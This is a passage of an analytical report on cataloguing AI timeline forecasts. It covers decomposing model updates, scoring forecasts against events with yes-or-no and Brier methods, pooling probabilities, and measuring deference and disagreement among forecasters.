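Because both forecasters used the same model, readers can compare their parameters and see that they moved to earlier dates for partly different reasons. Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although Lifland changed the doubling time less and reported no change in the required task length. One possible reason is that more doublings remained in Lifland's forecast, so a given cut in the doubling time saved more time.

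### Changing one assumption at a time

It is tempting to ask how much of Kokotajlo's update came from each of the two changes. A simplified calculation shows why this question may not have a single answer. Suppose that task length must double ten more times to reach the original requirement of three years, and that every doubling takes the same time. If N is the number of doublings left and d is the time each one takes, the wait is

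T = N × d = 10 × 5.5 = 55 months.

Cutting the requirement from three years to one makes it three times as short. That removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 doublings and leaves about 8.42. The possible combinations are:

| Assumptions changed | Calculation | Wait | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 5.5 | 55 months | None |
| Doubling time only | 10 × 4 | 40 months | 15 months |
| Required task length only | 8.42 × 5.5 | 46.3 months | 8.7 months |
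| Both | 8.42 × 4 | 33.7 months | 21.3 months |

The separate savings add up to 23.7 months, but making both changes saves only 21.3 because the sum counts some time twice. The lower requirement removes 1.58 doublings, and the sum still includes the 1.5 months that the faster doubling time would have saved on each of them, or about 2.4 months in total.

The amount that each assumption "explains" therefore depends on which one changes first:

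| Order | Saved by the doubling time | Saved by the required task length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time first | 15 months | 6.3 months | 21.3 months |
| Required task length first | 12.6 months | 8.7 months | 21.3 months |

The doubling time explains 70% of the change in the first order and 59% in the second. Averaging the two orders attributes 13.8 months of the change to the doubling time and 7.5 months to the required task length. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but its result is no more correct than that of either order. Three parameters have 6 possible orders, and seven have 5,040. A catalogue that breaks a disagreement into parts should publish the order it used or show the range across orders.

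The ten doublings in this illustration are invented, and the full AI Futures Model also includes changes in computing power and the effect of AI on research. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half, which is close to 21.3 months only by coincidence.

The shape of the trend can also change how much the other assumptions matter. Suppose the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take about 36 months, compared with 55 if the doubling time stays constant, and cutting the required task length to one year makes the forecast date 3.5 months earlier instead of 8.7. The same disagreement about the required length therefore changes the forecast date by less than half as much if progress accelerates.

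Kokotajlo used the full model to test how the shape of the trend affects the forecast. Replacing accelerating doublings with steady ones moved the date for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 with a four-month doubling time. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the other parameters should stay fixed, because the required task length may mean something different if the trend has a different shape. Any method that changes one assumption at a time has this problem.

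### Judgements outside the model

Lifland and Kokotajlo both treat the model's output as evidence and then adjust it. In December 2025, Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, but Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032. Lifland added time mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 but widened the range in both directions.

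The two final forecasts were about two and a half years apart. About one year of that gap came from the parameters and the rest from Lifland's adjustment, so a cataloguer who compared only the parameters would miss more than half of the disagreement. An entry from a shared model therefore needs both the model's output date and the date the author believes, along with the reasons for any difference.

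A model's structure can matter more than its parameter values. With Lifland's parameters, the new model's median date for a coding milestone was about five years later than the median from the model behind *AI 2027*, which used a slightly different milestone. The AI Futures Project attributes about one of those years to new parameter estimates and another to slower expected growth in computing power and staff. It attributes the other three to changes in how the model represents research, such as accounting for the computing power that experiments need and for improvements becoming harder to find. For the later stages, Kokotajlo thinks disputes about how to build the model matter more than evidence about its parameters.

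### Authors who reject the model

Some forecasters reject the model's structure. A critic might think that AI can't replace a company's coders without a breakthrough in how it learns, and give that breakthrough a 5% chance of happening each year. The median wait would then be about 13.5 years, or 162 months. The simplified calculation could match that date only with about 29.5 doublings of 5.5 months each, which would make the required task length roughly two million years.

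That entry would give the critic's date for the wrong reason, so new evidence would change it incorrectly. If METR found that the doubling time had fallen to four months, the calculated date would move almost four years earlier. The critic would have no reason to change the forecast, because they don't think faster progress on the current trend makes the breakthrough more likely.

Climate frameworks exclude some views in a similar way. The SSP1 story combines sustainability with strong economic growth, so it doesn't suit researchers who want to study a sustainable world with low growth. The IPCC acknowledges that standard stories have advantages but may narrow the range of futures researchers explore. If fifty people entered their assumptions into the AI Futures Model, the spread of their dates would leave out the views of anyone who thinks the model is wrong.

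AI forecasters also lack agreed measures for several inputs. Climate researchers can check a scenario's starting emissions against historical records. A cataloguer of AI forecasts can check a doubling time against METR's data, but has no comparable record of AI's research taste. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

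Even the METR trend has weaknesses. Kokotajlo points out that the people timed on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those timed on the shorter ones. Because of how METR fits its curve, improving at some tasks can lower a model's measured task length. Longer tasks are also increasingly expensive to build and test, so METR may not be able to keep measuring for long.

Nobody knows what task length would be enough. Kokotajlo asks whether one month would do or whether it might take 100 years. Going from one to the other takes log₂ 1,200 ≈ 10.2 doublings, or nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up programmers' work, but there is no reliable series of measurements.

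These are good reasons not to force every forecast into one model. They are weaker reasons to give up on a common format, because even a partly completed template can help locate a dispute. The critic and Kokotajlo could both answer some of the same questions:

| Question | Kokotajlo | Invented critic |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is task length doubling? | Every 4 months | Every 4 months |
| What task length would be enough to replace coders? | 1 year | Rejects the question |
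| Does AI need a breakthrough in learning first? | Not sure that it does | Yes, with a 5% chance each year |

The first row shows that they agree about the trend, so more data on task length would do little to settle their disagreement. Evidence that AI can automate research without a breakthrough in learning might do more.

A partial template can't show by how many years the disagreement shifts a forecast, because no single calculation includes both views. But authors can use one without agreeing on a model. The teams behind the 188 modelling frameworks in IIASA's database, for example, didn't have to agree on how the economy works to report their models' emissions in the same format.

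## Updating entries and scoring them against events

By 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of its 11 predictions and counted one hit. Seven weeks later, Todd (2026) concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly all forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The two verdicts don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different claims, people and scoring rules.

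### What an entry needs

To score a forecast, a cataloguer needs six things. The ledger's entry for a prediction by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has all of them:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" |
| Date made | 2016 |
| Deadline | 2021 |
| Resolution rule | Met if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, failed if their number kept growing |
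| Evidence | The number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 |
| Revisions | Added 24 June 2026, demoted for regrading a day later, graded wrong on 2 July, evidence updated on 17 August |

Comparing the fields shows that the rule doesn't match the prediction's wording. Hinton predicted that software would do better than radiologists, but the rule is based on whether it replaced them. Hospitals could hire more radiologists even if software read scans better. The rule isn't arbitrary, because Hinton also said that people should stop training radiologists. The prediction may have failed on its own wording too, but a headcount can't show whether it did.

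The evidence is also flawed. The September issue leads with a projection that the supply of radiologists will grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055, which has no bearing on a 2021 deadline.

Writing the scoring rule before the outcome is known prevents some of this. PYMNTS's *Settlement Methodology and Data Conventions* describes how a research firm settles prediction-market contracts about AI. The firm publishes the exact question, threshold and rounding rule when a contract opens and never changes them, and two researchers must independently reach the same result. Someone cataloguing old statements can't set the rule in advance, but can state what would change a verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for every claim it grades in a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027.

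### Keeping every version

*AI 2027* shows the problem with keeping only one version of a forecast. Its authors' most likely year for AGI was 2027, but their medians were later, so they gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and superintelligence a lower chance still. Boys Who Cried AI, a collection of failed predictions, lists the scenario as a forecast of superintelligence by the end of 2027. The site will presumably record a failure if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, even though the authors thought it probably wouldn't.

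The authors have also moved their dates since publication, first later and then earlier. Scoring only the latest date would reward forecasters for revising just before the answer became obvious, while scoring only the first would ignore everything they learned afterward.

In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that AI would handle 24-hour software tasks by the end of 2026. In March, Cotra raised this to more than 100 hours. The *AI Prophecy Index* uses the March figure as its headline and mentions the January one in the notes. If the result were 60 hours, the first forecast would be too low and the second too high, so each needs its own date and score.

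Catalogues change over time, so anyone citing one should save a dated copy. The AI Forecast Ledger had 12 entries on 15 August and 11 on 4 September, when "Agents earn revenue" was no longer listed. Two other entries had moved from "pending" to "on track". Sam Altman's prediction about AI agents also moved from No. 8 in the August edition of AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) to No. 7 in the October edition.

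### Why the two verdicts differ

The ledger's one hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Its four misses were Hinton's prediction and three others: Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that agents would join the workforce that year.

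Todd drew partly on forecasts made for a panel that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. These are some of the figures:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23%, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
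| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

From these and similar results, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

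The figures support the general direction better than they support the ranking. All four measures depend on how fast AI improves, so a group that guessed low on one would probably guess low on the rest, and the table amounts to fewer than four independent tests. In the 2022 existential-risk tournament, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

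**Choice of claims.** The ledger's compilers look for the "loudest" predictions, and most of its misses are about AI matching or replacing people. Todd mainly scores tests and revenue, and agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, likewise argues that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but that the world has not yet been transformed. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, similarly finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

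**Choice of forecasters.** Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies, the one group Todd also found too optimistic, so the two reviews largely agree about them. The ledger has no entries from the superforecasters or members of the public who expected too little.

**Yes-or-no scoring** records only whether an event happened by the predicted deadline, so it can't show that a forecast was too slow. If an event happens in 2030, a forecast of "by 2027" counts as a miss and a forecast of "by 2045" counts as a hit, despite being 15 years too slow. This method also settles the boldest forecasts first. In 2028, the ledger would show one miss and no hits, because the 2045 forecast would still be pending.

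Giving partial credit can also change a forecaster's success rate. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if each counts as half a hit.

**Late events.** In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, so the deadline was September 2025. The ledger counts this as a miss. Whether it has come true since then depends on whose code counts:

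| Code | Share written by AI | Reported for |
|---|---|---|
| Most Anthropic products | "effectively 100%" | February 2026 |
| All Anthropic code, including scripts and experiments | Over 90% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's production code | Over 80% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Google | 75% | 2026 |
| Microsoft, some projects | 20–30% | Probably April 2025 |

The first figure comes from an Anthropic executive quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*, and the next two come from The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026). Thubron also gives the last two in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* and warns that companies measure different things. On the most generous reading, Amodei's prediction came true about five months late. If it covered the whole industry, these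 figures don't show that it has come true.

### Collections of failures and convenient samples

Boys Who Cried AI has 34 entries, of which 14 are open and 20 are closed. Each closed entry has a paragraph headed "Why incorrect". The site has no label for a prediction that came true, so the lack of correct predictions among the 20 closed entries can't show how often people are right. The site is still useful as a history of how predictions fail.

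Some of the failures also depend on deadlines that the compilers supplied. Altman said in 2023 that jobs would "definitely" go away but named no date. The site gives the prediction a deadline of 2026 and closes it because Altman has since admitted that he had expected a larger effect on entry-level office jobs by now.

A scoring rule can bias a collection as much as the choice of entries can. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) counts "AGI by 2025" as wrong, but generally doesn't penalise people for "cautious underestimates" when something they ruled out happens. Under that rule, sceptics will tend to look more accurate than optimists even if both groups make errors of the same size.

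The list by jessicata has no such rule and includes successes. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that have verdicts, one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false or probably false. The correct one came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks. At least one of the false predictions underestimated AI. Jessica Taylor had doubted that it would solve a certain kind of word puzzle.

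Most of the others overestimated AI, whereas Todd found the opposite. jessicata calls the list a convenience sample and points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Asking a panel set questions reduces this selection bias.

### The Brier score

A yes-or-no verdict ignores how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score takes this into account:

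B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. For several forecasts, the scorer averages their scores.

The computer scientist from the start of this report gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. That forecast will score (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if AGI hasn't arrived by then and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it has.

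Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting what they believe. If the computer scientist really thinks the chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of

0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

Stating 0% would give 0.30 and stating 50% would give 0.25, both of which are worse.

### One near miss, scored three ways

In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous maths problems, in 2025. None did. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, so the scores here use that month as the event date.

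| Method | Score for McLau |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Failure |
| Months late | Eight to nine, if any AI model counts |
| Brier score | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Marking the prediction simply as a failure gives McLau the same score as someone whose prediction is still nowhere near coming true. Counting how many months late the event was preserves the difference, but it can make almost any forecast look merely early. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that happened 29 years after their deadline. Counting months also gives no result for events that never happen.

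The Brier score of 0.36 is worse than the 0.25 you get by always saying 50%. But one result isn't enough to show that 60% was a bad estimate. The score also doesn't reflect what happened in September.

Todd was far more cautious about a similar event, giving it a 7% chance by December 2027. It happened before then, so Todd's score is (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86, much worse than McLau's. The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, roughly 28 years too late. Yes-or-no scoring would count McLau's forecast as a miss and "by 2054" as a hit.

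### Distant dates and branching stories

Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, asks that forecasts have an objective measure and a deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that waiting for the deadline is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction of human extinction. Forecasts for 2100 have a milder version of this problem, because few of the forecasters will be alive to learn from the result.

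The Brier score doesn't help much with rare events either. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 and experts gave 3%. If humanity survives, their scores will be 0.00001 and 0.0009. Both are nearly perfect, though the experts' estimate was eight times as high. On the tournament's shorter-range questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

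Intermediate milestones let forecasters learn sooner. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Smaller losses will probably be observable much earlier, and Harford thinks they may help predict the larger ones. How much they help depends on whether both have the same causes; a forecaster could predict losses from AI fraud very well and still know little about extinction.

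Scenarios with branches are also hard to score because only one branch can happen. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* follows from a committee's decision to keep using a dangerous system. If a real company made the opposite decision, nobody could say whether the rest of that ending would have come true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that prediction markets deal with this by refunding bets when a condition fails. A catalogue could similarly mark such a forecast "void", which is fairer than "wrong". The part of *AI 2027* before the endings split doesn't have this problem, and its authors have graded some of it.

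### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what happened. For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, though one reader objected that a claim about models receiving "frequent" updates did not specify how frequent.

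| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the graders average. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave a figure between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, and the method they chose made those predictions look less accurate.

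A forecast's score also depends on which version is graded. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' April 2025 model, so a grader using that path would call the prediction almost exactly right. The graph they originally published contained an error, and a grader using it would find that progress was only 0.66 times the predicted pace, or about a third slower.

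Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, or roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those waits become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

which puts the same events between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

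Later assessments disagree. In October 2026, Todd put the pace at 70–90% and called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. Naam's measure covers the messy work that standard tests leave out, so the scenario could be close to right about test results but greatly overestimate how quickly AI improves at real work.

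## How catalogues reveal and hide disagreement

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, their estimate of the overall pace of progress depended on how they averaged the results. Any catalogue that combines forecasts into a single date or probability has the same problem. A single figure is easier to remember, but it may be one that none of the forecasters believes.

### Two pooling rules

The linear average of probabilities is the ordinary weighted mean. If forecaster i gives probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

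L = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The geometric average of odds works with odds, p / (1 − p), so that 25% becomes 1 to 3, or 0.333. It raises each forecaster's odds to the power of that forecaster's weight, multiplies the results, and turns the product back into a probability:

O = (p₁ / (1 − p₁))^w₁ × … × (pₙ / (1 − pₙ))^wₙ

G = O / (1 + O)

The five models in Epoch AI's 2023 review show how much the choice can matter. Eight Epoch AI staff rated how much they trusted each model, and the review used the average ratings as weights.

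| Model | Chance of advanced AI by 2050 | Odds | Weight | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 0.887 | 0.50 | 23.5% |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.124 | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Rate of discoveries | 8% | 0.087 | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| Brain simulation | 25% | 0.333 | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| Shifts in economic growth | 8% | 0.087 | 0.16 | 1.3% |

The last column adds up to a linear average of about 29%. The weighted product of the odds is 0.319, which gives a geometric average of about 24%.

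Epoch AI uses the linear rule for models because it treats each weight as the chance that a model's assumptions are right. It multiplies each model's weight by the chance of AI if that model is right, then adds the results to get the pooled probability. This assumes that exactly one of the five models is right, so it leaves no weight for the possibility that all of them are wrong. For the five judgement-based forecasts, Epoch AI uses the geometric rule because it reasons that each forecaster has already considered all the evidence.

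The choice of rule hardly matters for those judgements, because they range only from 40% to 63% for 2050, and both rules give 57%. The rules diverge when forecasters are far apart, so the pooled number is least reliable when they disagree most. In the extreme case, a single forecast of 0% makes the geometric average 0%, whatever the other forecasts are.

### Why Epoch AI printed 27%

Epoch AI's own linear average for 2050 is 27%, not 29%. According to its appendix, Epoch AI averaged the fitted gamma curves, which don't always match the values in the table.

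| Linear average of the five models | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the printed values | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Printed by Epoch AI | 8% | 27% | 54% |

The 2030 column supports this explanation. The biological anchors model gives 8% by 2030, and the other four give 1% to 6%. No average that gives those four any real weight can reach 8%, so at least one fitted curve must be higher in 2030 than the value in the table.

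The weights matter more than the curves or the pooling rule. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave it 0.14. The linear average for 2050 is about 41% with the first person's weights and 16% with the second's. Epoch AI publishes all eight sets of weights, so readers can see that the people doing the pooling also disagreed.

The pooled median for the five models is 2089, but none of them has its own median in the late 21st century. Two have medians of 2052 and 2064, and the other three have medians after 2100.

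The judgement-based forecasts pool to a median of 2045, much earlier than the model-based ones. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether the forecasters reject the models' methods or accept the methods and prefer different inputs. These are very different disagreements, and they can't be told apart from the two pooled dates. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to look at the ideas about technological change behind the forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts as independent data points.

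### Uncertain authors and divided authors

A wide pooled forecast can mean that each author is unsure, that the authors disagree, or both. The variance formula separates the two:

total variance = average of the authors' own variances + variance of the authors' means.

Suppose one author expects AGI around 2030 and another around 2050, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. Each forecast has a variance of 3² = 9. The means are each 10 years from the pooled mean of 2040, so the variance between them is 10² = 100. The total variance is 109, and the pooled standard deviation is √109 ≈ 10.4 years.

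Suppose two other authors both expect AGI around 2040, each with a standard deviation of 10.4 years. Their pooled forecast has the same mean and standard deviation as the divided pair's. The last row of the table assumes that every author's forecast follows a bell curve.

| | Divided pair | Uncertain pair |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' means | 2030 and 2050 | 2040 and 2040 |
| Each author's standard deviation | 3 years | 10.4 years |
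| Pooled mean | 2040 | 2040 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 10.4 years | 10.4 years |
| Share of variance between authors | 92% | 0% |
| Pooled chance of AGI between 2037 and 2043 | 1% | 23% |

A catalogue that kept only the pooled mean and standard deviation would make the pairs look identical, even though both members of the divided pair think AGI around 2040 is very unlikely. New evidence would also affect the pairs differently. If 2036 passes without AGI, the author who expected it in 2030 will have been badly wrong, because they gave that outcome only about a 2% chance. The uncertain pair gave it about 65%, so neither of them would need to revise their forecast much.

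The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues are more like the uncertain pair, since most of the spread in their growth forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty. If AI progress is rapid, their 80% range for annual GDP growth around 2050 runs from 1% to 7%. That six-point range is wider than the 1.8-point gap between the economists' and AI experts' medians for the same scenario.

Individual AI timelines can be just as wide. In *broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) looks at Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is well known for expecting advanced AI soon, and his median was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

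Ord argues that some apparent disputes come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than a few. Ord believes both, so a cataloguer who coded the statements as "short timeline" and "long timeline" would record a disagreement that may not exist.

The variance formula only works if each author's forecast has a mean date, which rules out anyone who gives "never" a real chance. For those authors, a cataloguer can compare the probabilities they give for a fixed year, such as 2050.

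### False agreement

Agreement between forecasters is good evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. Averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging this number of independent forecasts would:

n* = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8 independent ones. Adding 90 more raises this only to about 2. Nobody can calculate the correlation for AGI dates before AGI arrives, but there is plenty of evidence that it isn't zero.

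Epoch AI's table contains some of that evidence. Ajeya Cotra appears twice, once for the biological anchors model and once for a personal forecast that relies on it. Holden Karnofsky's forecast draws on several of the models in the table. Three of the ten rows therefore depend at least partly on Cotra's model. Epoch staff who trusted the model also tended to give more weight to Cotra's personal forecast.

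A survey in October 2022 asked people about deference, meaning adopting someone else's view because you trust their judgement. Its 91 respondents came from the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, online forums where people discuss AI risk. When asked whose timelines they relied on, they most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky came next. The answers show how many people's forecasts can come from one person's model, though anyone could take part, so the results may not even represent the forums' users.

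*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests wordings that show how much a person's timeline relies on someone else's work. One is for someone who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework, got 2030, and doesn't know whether they accept its assumptions. Another is for someone who uses Cotra's dates because Cotra seems to have thought about the question most. A catalogue that doesn't record deference would count both people as new forecasters.

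Whole methods can depend on each other too. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and computing models, which they call independent methods, all show it. But they also say that the models increasingly shape expectations and investment, so people who answer surveys or bet on markets may already have taken the models' results into account. They are more cautious about company spending, because the firms that invest most often predict AGI soonest.

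One language model playing many personas can easily produce false agreement, so a cataloguer should treat such a panel as one forecaster. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compares economic forecasts from a panel of this kind with those from a human panel. The gap between the personas' upper and lower quartiles was mostly below 0.001 percentage points, roughly a hundredth of the gap for the human forecasters. The personas were about as accurate as the people overall, but much less accurate than their agreement might suggest. Their average error for GDP growth two years ahead was 0.6 percentage points, hundreds of times the typical spread.

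A forecast based on someone else's work can still add information, for example if the forecaster checks Cotra's model, changes two inputs and still gets a similar date. That entry will look the same as one that just copies Cotra's date and adds no information, unless the catalogue records how each forecaster arrived at the date.

### What remains once the terms match

Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but not all of it. They don't estimate how much. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions. They trace what remains to three disputes:

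| Dispute | One view | Opposing view | Evidence that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | More computing power and data, with modest improvements to current methods, will lead to AGI | AI needs new methods, and perhaps a completely new approach | Whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle truly unfamiliar problems |
| Diffusion | Highly capable AI will spread quickly, partly by solving its own adoption problems | Regulation, liability, robotics and slow-moving organisations will delay it | Hard to settle before much more capable AI exists |
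| Takeoff | AI that automates AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks | Progress will be gradual and visible, or bottlenecks will hold it back for a decade or more | How much AI research AI is doing, and whether this speeds up results |

Separating the disputes helps because evidence on one may not bear on another. In a trial that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers worked 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Someone who expects slow diffusion can use this result to argue that AI's benefits are smaller than they seem, but it is weak evidence about whether a much more capable AI would spread quickly.

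People in the same dispute can define its terms differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far above what most economists expect. A cataloguer who recorded only "slow takeoff" could group Christiano's forecast with a forecast of 3% annual growth.

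*Why They Disagree* (2025) tries to measure the sources of disagreement about AI risk. It breaks arguments into premises and sorts the points on which people diverge by type. For existential risk, it uses 7,477 paired comparisons. If people were equally likely to diverge on every type of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of divergences |
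|---|---|---|
| Facts | 38.6% | 18.7% |
| How causes lead to effects | 28.7% | 36.9% |
| Values | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.3% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 3.1% |

People diverged on forecasts more than twice as often as the number of forecast premises would suggest, and on facts about half as often. Definitions made up 3% of divergences. This fits the view that better definitions alone won't end the argument, but definitions can still matter to a catalogue, because the percentages count divergences without measuring their size. A single definitional difference, such as the one between HLMI and FAOL, can move a date by more than half a century. People may also not notice that they are using the same word in different senses.

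### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring two opposing groups closer to agreement. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants were 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community recommended the concerned experts.

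All participants forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts | 25% | 20% |

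Even the concerned group's five-point drop wasn't clearly due to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public starting to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases where a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

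Pooling the two groups' final medians would be a poor way to report this result. With equal weights, the linear average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric average of odds gives 1.7%. The choice of averaging method changes the answer about sixfold, and neither answer is close to what either group believed.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. An example with invented numbers shows how a crux can narrow a disagreement. Suppose the question is whether AI passes a test of its ability to operate without human help.

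| | Concerned expert | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI passes | 60% | 20% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, before the result | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Risk if AI passes | 30% | 3% | 27 points |
| Risk if AI fails | 17.5% | 0.5% | 17 points |

Each person's current forecast is the weighted average of their two possible later ones. For the expert, that is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 17.5% = 25%. Neither person expects their own view to move on average, but each expects the other's to come closer. Someone who puts the chance of a pass halfway between them, at 40%, expects a gap of

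0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 17 = 21 points,

which is three points smaller than before. If the expert and the sceptic agreed on the chance of a pass, the expected gap would stay at 24 points.

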